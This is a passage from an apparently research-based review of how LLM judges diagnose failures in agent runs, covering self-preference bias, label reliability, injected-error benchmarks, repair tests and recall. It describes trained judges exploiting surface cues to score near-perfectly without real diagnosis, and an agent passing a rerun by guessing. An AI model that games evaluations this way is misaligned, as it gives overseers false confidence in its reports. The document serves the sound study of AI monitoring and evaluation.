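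In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of the four LLM judges of complaint handling gave its largest advantage to models from its own family, though the effect was weakest for GPT-5. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which compares answers of equal quality, eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. Developers can't assume that a judge favours its own family, or correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment, so they have to test the particular judge they use.

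Counsel's human labels allow a more direct test than flag rates, because they show which flags were false. With high effort, 23 of GPT-OSS-120B's 218 flags (11%) were false in the shop runs of its smaller relative, GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 38 of 157 (24%) in Qwen3's runs, which were of similar length. When Qwen3 was the judge, the rates were close, with 12 of 117 flags (10%) false for GPT-OSS-20B and 10 of 87 (11%) for its own model. They were also close for GPT-OSS-120B with low effort, at 41% and 44%. The high-effort difference could be due to self-preference. It could also arise because Qwen3 wrote somewhat longer replies in the shop, which gave the judge more text to object to.

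## How far the reference labels can be trusted

Every accuracy figure for a judge depends on the reference labels. Labels from human annotators, model votes and inserted errors each have their own weaknesses.

### How often people agree on the cause

Researchers often have two or more people look for the decisive step independently, and measure how often they agree before they discuss their answers. Chen and colleagues did this for TraceElephant, and Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, did it for RootSE, a set of failed coding runs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, used the same method for CUAErrorBench, which contains failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer, as did a separate team, Zhang and colleagues, for LongRCA Bench.

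| Collection | Step, corrected for chance | Step, raw exact agreement | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | 0.64 (alpha) | – | 0.72 (alpha) |
| RootSE | 0.78 (kappa) | – | One agent per run |
| CUAErrorBench | – | 85.8% | One agent per run |
| LongRCA Bench | – | 40.3% | 66.1% (raw) |

For steps, the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is probably small, because each run has so many steps to choose from. Correcting for chance can only lower a figure, so the kappa for LongRCA Bench can't be above 0.40. RootSE runs average about 50 steps, so two people who picked steps at random would agree 2% of the time, and a kappa of 0.78 would correspond to raw agreement of about 78%. If both people favoured the same few steps and chance agreement rose to 10%, the same kappa would correspond to raw agreement of 80%.

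Agreement on the exact step ranges from 40% to 86%, and much of that range is probably due to how researchers chose and presented the runs. Wang and colleagues started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may point to several separate mistakes. The kappa of 0.78 therefore describes agreement on failures that the researchers selected partly because they were likely to have one cause.

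The 85.8% for CUAErrorBench may also be high because an automatic debugger influenced the annotators. The annotation protocol describes people checking diagnoses that the debugger had proposed. If both annotators saw the same proposal before they chose a step, they would have been more likely to agree.

LongRCA Bench has the lowest agreement and the longest runs. Twenty-two computer science students labelled the runs, typically taking 30 to 40 minutes on each, and 294 runs received labels from two or three students. Of the 185 pairs of labels that differed, 118 were more than 20 steps apart and only 31 were within five. Two students who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different agents, the median distance between their labels was 42 steps, so they had evidently formed different accounts of the failure.

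People can disagree this much even when they don't have to judge what caused the failure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to find the first false step in 18 physics solutions written by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step, or 64.3% when adjacent steps also counted as agreement. The main source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and drops it. Wang and colleagues had told their annotators to mark an error only once the agent settled on a flawed direction, which may have helped them agree.

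Human agreement is also a fairer standard for judges than 100%. The best method on LongRCA Bench is RCTA, Zhang and colleagues' own system, which summarises the run in segments, retrieves suspicious steps, and compares them with earlier instructions. On the runs with several labels, RCTA matched a randomly chosen student's step 23.5% of the time, while another student matched it 40.3% of the time. When any step within five counted as a match, the figures were 36.2% and 50.3%. RCTA is clearly worse than a student, but its 16.8-point gap to a student on exact matches is much smaller than its 76.5-point gap to a perfect score.

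### Runs with more than one valid cause

When one agent makes an error and a second agent that should have caught it misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the second. Under the rules of LongRCA Bench, the fault always stays with the agent that introduced the error. A judge that blames the same agent under both rules will be wrong on one of the benchmarks.

Even one set of rules can leave several defensible answers. In an example from LongRCA Bench, a team of agents plans a three-day trip with a budget of 1,200 dollars. At steps 73 to 77, one agent records five places to stay and treats each nightly price as the total for two nights. A checking agent later approves the budget. Another agent corrects a different sum but leaves the lodging price unchanged. At the correct price, lodging costs 634 dollars and flights cost 596, for a total of 1,230 dollars, which is over budget even without food.

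The reference label is step 73, the first of the five records, but the team booked the place recorded at step 74. Correcting step 73 alone would have changed only the price of a place the team didn't book. A judge that names step 74 therefore arguably gives the better answer, but it scores zero on exact-step accuracy. The labelled error also explains a budget problem, which the benchmark's program never tested for. The program failed this itinerary on what it classes as common-sense rules.

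Rerunning the agent can show that a labelled step was a cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues' annotators corrected the labelled step in 30 sampled runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs then succeeded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the step was the only cause. Correcting a different step might also have made the same runs succeed. To show that a step is the earliest decisive error, someone would also have to try correcting the steps before it.

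### Scoring against another annotator

If annotators disagree this often, a ranking of judges might depend on whose labels the researchers used. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 294 LongRCA Bench runs that had several labels. For each run, they picked one student's label at random and scored all six methods against it. They repeated this 10,000 times.

RCTA had the highest exact-step accuracy in every repetition. It scored 21.8% against the final labels, for which experts had settled the students' disagreements. Against the students' own labels it averaged 23.5%, and the middle 95% of repetitions fell between 21.1% and 25.9%. ECHO, the strongest of the other methods, scored 17.0% against the final labels and averaged 17.6% against the students'. The order of all six methods stayed the same in 98% of repetitions for exact-step accuracy, but in only 72% when answers within five steps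 also counted as correct.

The choice of annotator therefore has little effect on which method scores highest, but the label for a single run can still depend on who annotated it. Two students can each agree with a judge on about a quarter of the runs, but on different runs. A developer debugging one failure needs the right answer for that failure. The test also can't detect mistakes that all the students made.

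One source of shared mistakes is the summaries that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, a language model, wrote to help the students navigate each run. The model didn't suggest a cause, but students could more easily miss an event that a summary left out. RCTA also works partly from model-written summaries, and its main test used DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it could overlook the same events as the students. This probably doesn't explain RCTA's lead, because on a 200-run sample it also found the exact step more often than the other methods with GPT-5.6 Sol (30.0% against 18.5% for the next best) and Kimi K3 (31.5% against 20.5%).

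### Labels from a vote of models

Human labels are slow to produce, so some researchers use models to label runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,496 failed runs to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each to name the step that caused the failure. All the models that gave a valid answer chose the same step in 766 runs, and two of the three agreed in another 346, so models alone decided about three-quarters of the labels. People decided the other 384.

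Scoring a judge against such labels is circular. Suppose all three models blame the refund run's failure on the missing "#" at step 3, because the error message stands out. Step 3 then becomes the reference label, so a judge that makes the same mistake is marked right and one that correctly names step 5 is marked wrong. A unanimous vote doesn't rule this out, since models with similar training can make the same mistake. A judge from the same model family as one of the voters may have a further advantage.

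Another reason for caution is that the three voting models each read the whole run in one pass. When Jin and colleagues tested one-pass reading with other models on human-labelled runs, the models found the labelled step in only 3% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the collection. The voting models may be better, and agreement between them filters out some errors, but nobody has reported how often their votes match careful human labels on these runs.

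Jin and colleagues avoid the circularity in their main results by using the votes only for training. ReCast is a small model that takes the internal activations of a larger one (Qwen3.5-27B) as input and scores every step. After training on the model-made labels, it found the human-labelled step in 45.4% of the short Who&When runs and 33.3% of the long ones, compared with 39.8% and 24.1% for the best other method. The votes must therefore contain useful information about what people regard as the cause, but they could still be too unreliable for evaluating a judge.

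### Injected errors

Researchers who insert an error themselves know where it is. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, from 15 agent frameworks and covering text, images and video. Its builders start with a successful run and insert an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The agent then continues without the instruction. According to Jin and colleagues, the builders keep the run only if its outcome changes from success to failure.

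This filter gives the labels a causal basis that most human labels lack, since the same run succeeded without the error. Some labels can still be wrong, because agents also fail by chance. Suppose an agent that resumes a successful run partway through succeeds again 80% of the time. Researchers insert 50 fatal errors and 50 harmless ones, each in a separate run. All 50 runs with a fatal error fail, and so do 10 of the others, for unrelated reasons. The filter keeps these 60 runs, 10 of them with wrong labels. Human review could catch some of these cases, but in their comparison of benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues list only 100 of the 12,326 runs as reviewed by people.

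A bigger concern is that inserted errors may be easy to recognise for reasons that don't apply to natural ones. RecordRoute and ReCast were both far more accurate on Who&When Pro than on natural failures. ReCast reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark, compared with 27% to 45% on collections of natural failures. Part of the gap may come from run length and how closely the training runs resemble the test runs. But an agent secretly told to make a mistake may also write differently while making it.

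### Finding the error without reading the run

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests of whether a benchmark measures diagnosis or something easier:

- **Input restriction.** Give a simple program only a fragment of the run, such as the text of one step. If it finds the labelled step anyway, a high score doesn't require understanding the run.
- **Cue following.** Move or reword a telltale clue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answers change.
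- **Residual accuracy.** Score the judge only on the runs that the simple program gets wrong.
- **Aggregation.** Recompute the scores with a different mix of failures or a different scoring rule, and see whether the ranking survives.

The first test covered the two text-based agents in Who&When Pro that record their reasoning at each step: ALFAgent, which does household chores in a text game, and smolagents. The simple program scores each step separately, using only the words and word pairs in its reasoning, and picks the highest-scoring step. It found the labelled step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents runs. GPT-4.1, which saw the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors in the ALFAgent runs.

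One ALFAgent run shows why this is suspicious. The agent, looking for a book, notes at step 7 that a drawer is empty. At step 8 it writes that the book "has been accounted for" and heads for the sofa to put it down. A reader needs the earlier steps to see that this is false, yet the program picks step 8 from that step's wording alone. It tends to pick steps with words that declare progress, such as "already" and "now". Some inserted errors are obvious from their wording. Of the 53 meant to make the agent repeat itself, 46 begin with "Repetitive loop". But deleting such stock phrases and retraining the program lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%.

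Xu and Gao acknowledge that the program might be detecting plain statements of a mistake rather than signs that the mistake was inserted. In another run, the agent argues that a CD will do in place of a cellphone, which looks odd even without the other steps for comparison. Under either explanation, a judge can score very well on these runs without comparing any two steps, and an agent that makes a natural mistake usually doesn't announce it.

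ALFAgent has an even simpler clue to the error's location, because the steps the agent takes after the inserted error contain no recorded reasoning. Without using what any step says, one can therefore pick the last step with recorded reasoning and be correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

Xu and Gao also tested whether judges use these clues by having another model reword the reasoning at the error step. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed. Both judges also did worse on errors with an explicit mention of a loop than on the rest. GPT-4.1 found 15% of those errors and 68% of the others. Ordinary prompted judges don't seem to depend on these clues, so their modest scores are more believable than the near-perfect scores of trained systems.

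Residual accuracy can mislead when evaluators look at it alone. In 123 of 168 runs by an agent that answers questions about videos, the labelled error is at the last step. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the other 45 errors, or 60%, which suggests skill. But it missed 39 of the 123 errors at the last step, so overall it did worse than a program that always names the last step.

### What a judge learns from such labels

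Developers might train a judge on a large set of injected errors and then use it on their own agents. To see what such a judge learns, Xu and Gao trained two small open models twice each on the ALFAgent labels and tested them on tasks outside the training data. They then had DeepSeek V4 Pro fill in missing reasoning after the error with one plausible sentence per step, leaving the error and everything before it unchanged. The table shows how often each judge found the labelled step, in per cent.

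| Judge | Original runs | With reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |

The trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points of accuracy, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. The added text alone can't explain this, because the word-based program, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points. Adding a generic sentence to every step before the error did not lower the trained judges' accuracy, but adding it after the error lowered their accuracy by 1 to 59 points.

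At most 26 of 310 answers moved to the new last step, so the judges hadn't simply learned to name the last step with reasoning. Most of their lost answers moved to other steps late in the run. The larger trained model also remained well ahead of its untrained version after the change. It may have learned something about the errors themselves, or it may have relied on their wording, which the added text didn't change.

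A developer whose agent records reasoning at every step would get the poor results in the right-hand column, and could not predict them from the benchmark score of nearly 100%. Xu and Gao tested only one agent's runs, so the size of the loss may differ for other agents. The risk applies to any judge trained on errors that all came from the same insertion procedure.

### Scoring rules that reward blaming everyone

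The choice of scoring rule can make a useless method look effective, as Xu and Gao found with Aegis. In this benchmark, a method must identify the agent or agents at fault in a conversation. Its scores include micro-F1, which pools the blamed agents from all conversations before computing precision and recall.

Blaming every agent in every conversation scored a micro-F1 of 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone. Micro-F1 allows high recall to make up for false accusations. A developer would have to investigate each of those accusations, so the share of exact matches is closer to what matters in practice.

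Blaming every speaker should give a recall of 100%, but it gave only 70.2% because many of the labels were faulty. In the 600 conversations that Xu and Gao examined, 417 labels contain an agent name that doesn't match any name on the list of speakers. Of these, 275 differ from a listed name only in capital letters or stray spaces. Fixing those raised GPT-4.1's micro-F1 from 50.0% to 67.3%, without any change in its diagnoses.

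### How the mix of failures decides the winner

AFTraj contains injected and natural failures from coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. The test set has 163 failures, 108 injected and 55 natural. The judge reads each run one turn at a time, and the turn it names when it first reports an error counts as its answer.

Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a trained classifier that only weighs the words in the current turn. Each was right on exactly 82 of the 163 failures, or 50.3%. The two results look identical until the failures are separated by type:

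| | Injected failures | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Let w be the share of injected failures in a test. The two methods tie when their overall accuracies are equal:

65.7w + 20.0(1 − w) = 48.1w + 54.5(1 − w)

17.6w = 34.5(1 − w)

w = 34.5 / (17.6 + 34.5) ≈ 0.66

In the actual test, 108 of the 163 failures (also 66%) are injected. The tie therefore results from the benchmark's mix of injected and natural failures. With equal numbers of both, GPT-4.1 would lead 51.3% to 42.9%. With only natural failures, the kind developers face, it would lead 54.5% to 20.0%.

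The type of task may explain some of this difference, because every coding failure in the test set is injected, while most failures on general agent tasks are natural. On general tasks alone, the classifier's advantage on injected failures over natural ones shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, a gap that could be chance with only 68 failures. Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 failures from general tasks, comparing a classifier that reads a turn's words with one that uses only its form, such as its length, its position and which agent wrote it. Reading the words helped a great deal on injected failures (64.2% against 44.6%) but not on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%).

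For natural failures, a program that reads almost none of the words found 63% of the labelled turns, so these labels must also follow simple patterns, perhaps because certain agents are usually labelled as at fault. LongRCA Bench has a similar pattern in its runs from VitaBench, a set of everyday service tasks. In those runs, always choosing the agent most often labelled as at fault is right 82.4% of the time, the same as RCTA.

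Jin and colleagues report that several language models proposed and verified the labels for AFTraj's natural failures, so part of GPT-4.1's lead on those failures could reflect agreement between language models. Having people label the 55 natural failures in the test set, without seeing the existing labels, would show how large that part is.

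## Whether acting on the diagnosis improves the agent

A repair test scores a diagnosis without a reference label. Someone corrects the step that the judge named, lets the agent continue from there, and checks whether the task now succeeds. For the refund run, a program would restore the conversation and the shop's database to their state just before step 5, replace the agent's offer with one of 48 dollars for the glass bottle, and let the same agent continue. τ-bench's usual check of the final database would determine whether the task succeeded. If the judge had blamed the missing "#" at step 3, the agent would presumably be just as likely to confuse the bottles after that correction, so the diagnosis would score low.

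The test only works where developers can return the environment to an earlier state, as they can with a simulated shop. They can't do this once a real customer has read an email the agent sent.

### The retry control

Some failed runs would succeed on a second try without help, so evaluators need a control group of runs that they restart without the correction.

Suppose a developer restarts each of 100 failed refund runs twice, once as a plain retry and once with the correction suggested by the diagnosis. Plain retries succeed in 20 runs and corrected ones in 35, so the diagnoses account for only 15 percentage points of the 35% repair rate. If corrections never spoil a retry that would have worked, the diagnoses fixed 15 of the 80 runs that would have failed again on a plain retry, or about 19%. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is roughly 3 to 27 points. With the same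 success rates but only 40 runs in each group, it would be about −4 to 34, so the difference could be due to chance.

Both groups also need the same number of attempts. If every task has a 20% chance of success on each try, three plain retries will succeed at least once 49% of the time, which is more often than a single repair with a 35% success rate.

Where a retry starts also matters, because restarting from the beginning lets the agent redo every step, while restarting from step 5 keeps its earlier work, including any mistakes.

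### Feedback that does worse than a plain retry

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks, collected 536 failures, and compared six ways of retrying.

| Method | Attempts | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without feedback | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Full rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun with criticism from a separate agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
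| Replay up to a random step, then continue | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay up to the last step, then continue | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay up to a suspicious step, then continue with a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

Criticizing the final answer fixed fewer failures than giving no criticism. The targeted method fixed almost three times as many failures as plain reruns, with a third of the attempts. It uses rules and a judge to look for four symptoms: a broken constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved technical error, and a mismatch between plan, action and result. It then gives the agent an instruction that depends on the symptom. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction.

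Reruns can also fail where the original run succeeded. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. And a rerun can pass without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because they couldn't extract the weather data. They couldn't extract it in a rerun either, but they guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the guess happened to be correct. A repair test relies on the same outcome check, so it would count that guess as a success.

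### Repairing a run with one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark from 62 failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. The runs average 66 steps. A judge reads the whole run and names one step and one replacement action, such as reading a document or issuing a different refund. The program discards or shortens free text in that action, so the judge can't slip the agent a plan. The score is

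causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action repeated

with five continuations for each. The best of 13 judges, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 32.3. None of the differences between judges was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. No judge repaired 5 of the 62 failures.

This control is weaker than it looks because it keeps the agent's mistake. In the refund run, it would measure how often the agent recovered after offering 54 dollars, not how often it would have made the right offer if asked again. Replays from random steps succeeded 27.7% of the time, presumably because many of them began before the decisive mistake and gave the agent another chance to avoid it. Grok's corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, about 28 points more. That difference is closer to what a developer would gain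 over simply retrying, but it may still be high for ordinary failures, since Canale and Soulis kept only failures that restarts seldom fixed.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine judges rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email. Two other judges had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none without the lookup. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed all five continuations, compared with three successes in five without the change.

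A benchmark with a single reference label would have marked either step 34 or step 43 as wrong, even though both repairs worked. But repairing a step can rescue a run even when the failure began elsewhere. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy early in a run and issues the wrong refund much later. Correcting the refund would rescue the run, and so would making the agent read the policy, so both diagnoses earn full credit. But a developer needs the second diagnosis to understand why the next refund will also be wrong. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and say that a study of why agents fail also needs labels.

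### Machine diagnoses against human ones

In CUADebug, Zhang and colleagues tested whether diagnoses helped Claude 4.5 Sonnet recover from 144 failed desktop tasks. Each diagnosis gave the faulty step, the type of error, the evidence and a correction. In one experiment the agent restarted just before the faulty step, and in the other it continued from where the failed run had stopped. Both experiments included a control in which the agent received the history but no diagnosis.

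| Help for the agent | Success after restarting before the faulty step | Success after carrying on from the end |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Its own diagnosis | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Diagnosis by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Machine diagnosis plus a memory of earlier failures | 29.9% | 25.7% |
| Human diagnosis | 31.9% | 29.2% |

In the first experiment, Gemini's diagnoses produced about four-fifths of the gain from human ones, although they named the human-labelled step in only 29.2% of the runs. However, the agent restarted from the step Gemini had named when given Gemini's diagnosis, but from the human-labelled step in the other conditions. The prompts also differed in format. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a comparison of packages rather than of diagnoses alone.

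The second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because every run resumed from the same point. Gemini's diagnoses added 9 points and human diagnoses added 17. Diagnostic accuracy may therefore matter more than it appeared to in the first experiment, though the difference between Gemini and people was only 11 runs and could be partly chance.

In each experiment, the agent's own diagnosis turned only two more failed runs into successes than the control did. This and the weak results for reflection in Luan and colleagues' study suggest that asking an agent what it did wrong is unlikely to help much.

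### Repairs without a retry control

Wang and colleagues reported the highest repair rate, 30 out of 30, when they checked their labels on coding runs. Their annotators wrote each correction themselves, without looking at the reference solution, by replacing either the agent's flawed reasoning or its faulty edit. Wang and colleagues describe no matching set of uncorrected restarts, but that matters less than usual because even if plain restarts succeeded 80% of the time, 30 successes out of 30 would happen only about once in 800 tries. However, the experiment doesn't test a machine's diagnosis or correction.

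The control matters much more for *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports lower repair rates. DoVer splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan. For each part, a model proposes which step was faulty and why, then edits either the plan or the lead agent's instruction to another agent. The system replays the run up to the edit, then continues three times with the edit in place.

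DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts one as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two continuations but make little or no progress. Most of the other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents don't follow the edited instruction.

| Failed runs | Repairs tried | Continuations that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
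|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench tasks | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA tasks | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (maths problems) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The main results include no unaided reruns for comparison. If an unaided continuation had a 20% chance of success, about 10% of diagnoses would pass the two-out-of-three test by luck, not far below the 15% and 16% on the harder tasks. The 49% on maths problems is even harder to interpret because the agents had solved 2,186 of the 2,400 problems on their first attempt, so some of the 214 failures were probably bad luck that a retry would have fixed.

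Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-correction methods, neither of which turned any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When into a success. But those methods started from the finished run and either revised its answer or allowed one more round, so the agents couldn't retry the steps where things had gone wrong.

*AgentDebug* (2025) finds the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. It reports a 26% relative improvement in task success across household tasks, web shopping and GAIA. That could mean a rise from 20% to about 25% or from 50% to 63%, and the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from retrying without feedback.

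### Testing the cause on new tasks

A successful repair corrects one run, but a developer deciding what to fix also needs to know whether the agent will make the same mistake on other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by building new tasks around the suspected cause.

ProbeAgent first has a model explain a failure by stating what the agent did or left out, when, under what condition, and what it should have done. For example, an agent might add up figures from a spreadsheet but stop before saving the required report. The suspected condition is that the task asks for a saved file after a calculation. ProbeAgent then creates tasks that keep this condition but change the subject, data or format, such as a database query whose result the agent must save. The same agent attempts each new task up to three times, and a judge decides whether the mistake recurred.

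A badly built task would invalidate the test, so ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model then reviews the task. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, this review rejected 638 candidates that had already passed the automatic checks, most often because an agent could have passed by taking a shortcut.

ProbeAgent tested 119 explanations in this way:

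| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough new tasks, about half described a mistake that the agent never repeated. Those explanations may still be correct, since the agent may rarely make the mistake or the new tasks may lack whatever triggered it. A developer can reasonably leave such mistakes until later.

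The 20 recurring mistakes are better candidates for a fix, though the rule for recurrence is generous. A task counts if the mistake occurs in just one of three attempts, so a mistake with a 30% chance per attempt would show up in about 66% of tasks. The test also depends on a judge that has the explanation when it looks for the mistake. And the test can't confirm by itself that the condition matters. If the agent forgets to save files in every kind of task, it will also forget in the new ones, whether or not a calculation comes first. Huang and colleagues would need matching tasks without the condition to tell whether it makes a difference.

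### Turning critiques into lasting changes

Developers ultimately want an agent that does better on tasks it hasn't seen. GEPA, a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues published in 2025, uses written critiques for this purpose. A language model reads the transcripts of a few runs along with any feedback from the grader, writes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt for part of the system. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same few tasks and keeps it if the score improves. It then builds on prompts that did best on at least some tasks in a separate set.

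Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights using only numeric rewards. GEPA scored up to about 20 percentage points higher and needed up to 35 times fewer runs. Written critiques plausibly made each run more useful, because they can describe a specific mistake, such as ignoring the second half of a question, while a reward of 0 shows only that the agent failed.

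The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written critiques, because GEPA rewrites prompts while the other method changes weights. It also doesn't show that the critiques were accurate. GEPA discards any prompt that lowers the score, so a wrong critique wastes a few runs but does no lasting harm. This is the strongest case for using unchecked critiques as leads, but it only holds if the outcome score is good enough to reject the bad critiques. If the answer key required the agent to grant forbidden refunds, GEPA would keep prompts that taught the agent to grant them.

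### Wrong diagnoses that help and right ones that don't

A vague diagnosis can be enough to repair a run. In 33 of the failures Canale and Soulis studied, part of the information was in images, such as a photographed damage form. Two of the judges could read only text, yet they scored 42.4 and 39.4 points on these failures, compared with an average of 39.3 for all the judges. In 17 of the runs, the agent had never opened an image, so a judge could often repair the run by getting the agent to look, without knowing what the image contained.

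Even a wrong diagnosis may help by prompting the agent to slow down or try another route. A plain retry doesn't control for this, because it gives the agent no new text. Developers can test for it by giving some agents an equally detailed diagnosis from a different run. If those agents recover as often as agents given a diagnosis of their own run, the content of the diagnosis didn't cause the improvement.

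An agent may be unable to act on a correct diagnosis. When Zhang and colleagues' agent restarted with a human diagnosis, it still failed to correct the original error in 69 of 144 runs, according to a judge that compared the new runs with the human annotations. In one DoVer run, the browsing agent received an edited instruction to jump to the bottom of an article, where it would find the link it needed. It had no tool for jumping there, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link.

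DoVer classed that diagnosis as inconclusive. Ma and colleagues then read the inconclusive runs, added a tool for scrolling to the bottom, and fixed the agent's handling of PDF files. With those changes, DoVer's edits solved three tasks that they had failed to solve before.

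## Missed errors and the estimation of failure rates

A developer with time for one fix will usually want to fix the most common failure, and might count critiques to find it. That count includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out the failures it missed. If a judge flags a refund agent for confusing similar items in 30% of its runs, the true rate is 30% only if there are as many misses as false alarms.

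Suppose the agent has completed 1,000 runs and confused two items in 400 of them. The judge flags 240 of those 400 runs, along with 60 runs in which the agent chose the right item.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confused the items | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Agent chose the right item | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The judge's precision is 240/300, or 80%, and its recall is 240/400, or 60%. Counting the judge's flags gives a raw failure rate of 30%, while the true failure rate is 40%.

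The developer doesn't know the totals in the right-hand column. They can check all 300 flagged runs and learn that 240 of the flags are correct, but the other 700 runs could contain anywhere from 0 to 700 failures. The true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 94%, and checking the flags more carefully won't narrow that range. The human checks in Counsel and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard covered only flagged runs, so they can't be used to estimate recall, which is required to estimate the failure rate.

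The developer can estimate how many failures the judge missed by reading a random sample of the runs it passed. In a sample of 100 of the 700 passed runs, they should find about 23 failures, which suggests that the judge missed about 160 in all. Rare failures require a larger sample, because finding none in 100 passed runs is still compatible with a failure rate of 3% among all 700, or about 20 missed failures.

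### Runs in which people marked every error

Measuring a judge's recall over whole runs requires people to search the entire run for errors, independently of the judge's flags. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with software debugging experience go through 148 runs step by step. The runs came from a team of agents working on GAIA tasks and a coding agent working on SWE-bench. The annotators found 841 errors and recorded the location, category, evidence and impact of each. Annotating and checking one run took nearly two hours.

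The best of eight judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 18% on the GAIA runs and 5% on the coding runs for getting both the step and the category right. Some categories were much harder than others. For failures to keep track of earlier context or instructions, nearly every judge had an F1 of 0.00, meaning it correctly flagged none of them. A count of these failures based on those judges' critiques would include no correct reports, however many failures occurred.

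TRAIL's own counts don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use either, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, measured recall directly on 59 of TRAIL's GAIA runs, which contain 281 marked errors. They replaced the single judge with several specialised ones, each covering one aspect of the run, such as plan quality, tool choice or wasted effort. People then checked whether the judges' critiques identified each known error.

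| Impact of the error | Errors marked by people | Found by TRAIL's judge | Found by the specialised judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57 | 23% | 81% |
| Medium | 95 | 41% | 97% |
| High | 129 | 79% | 100% |
| All | 281 | 55% | 95% |

TRAIL's judge missed minor errors far more often than serious ones, so high-impact errors make up 66% of the errors it found but only 46% of those that people marked. A developer who relied on the judge's tally would overestimate the average severity of the agent's mistakes.

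The 95% recall is the highest in these studies, but there is no usable precision figure to go with it. Jia and colleagues report precision of 37% to 88% for the individual judges, which they calculated using only the 281 known errors, to test whether each judge reacted to the kind of error it was responsible for. A complaint about a faultless step doesn't count against any judge, so this recall can't by itself support an estimate of the failure rate.

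### Later results on TRAIL

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 on TRAIL in two ways. The model either read the whole run in a single call, or assessed each step separately and also looked for patterns across the run.

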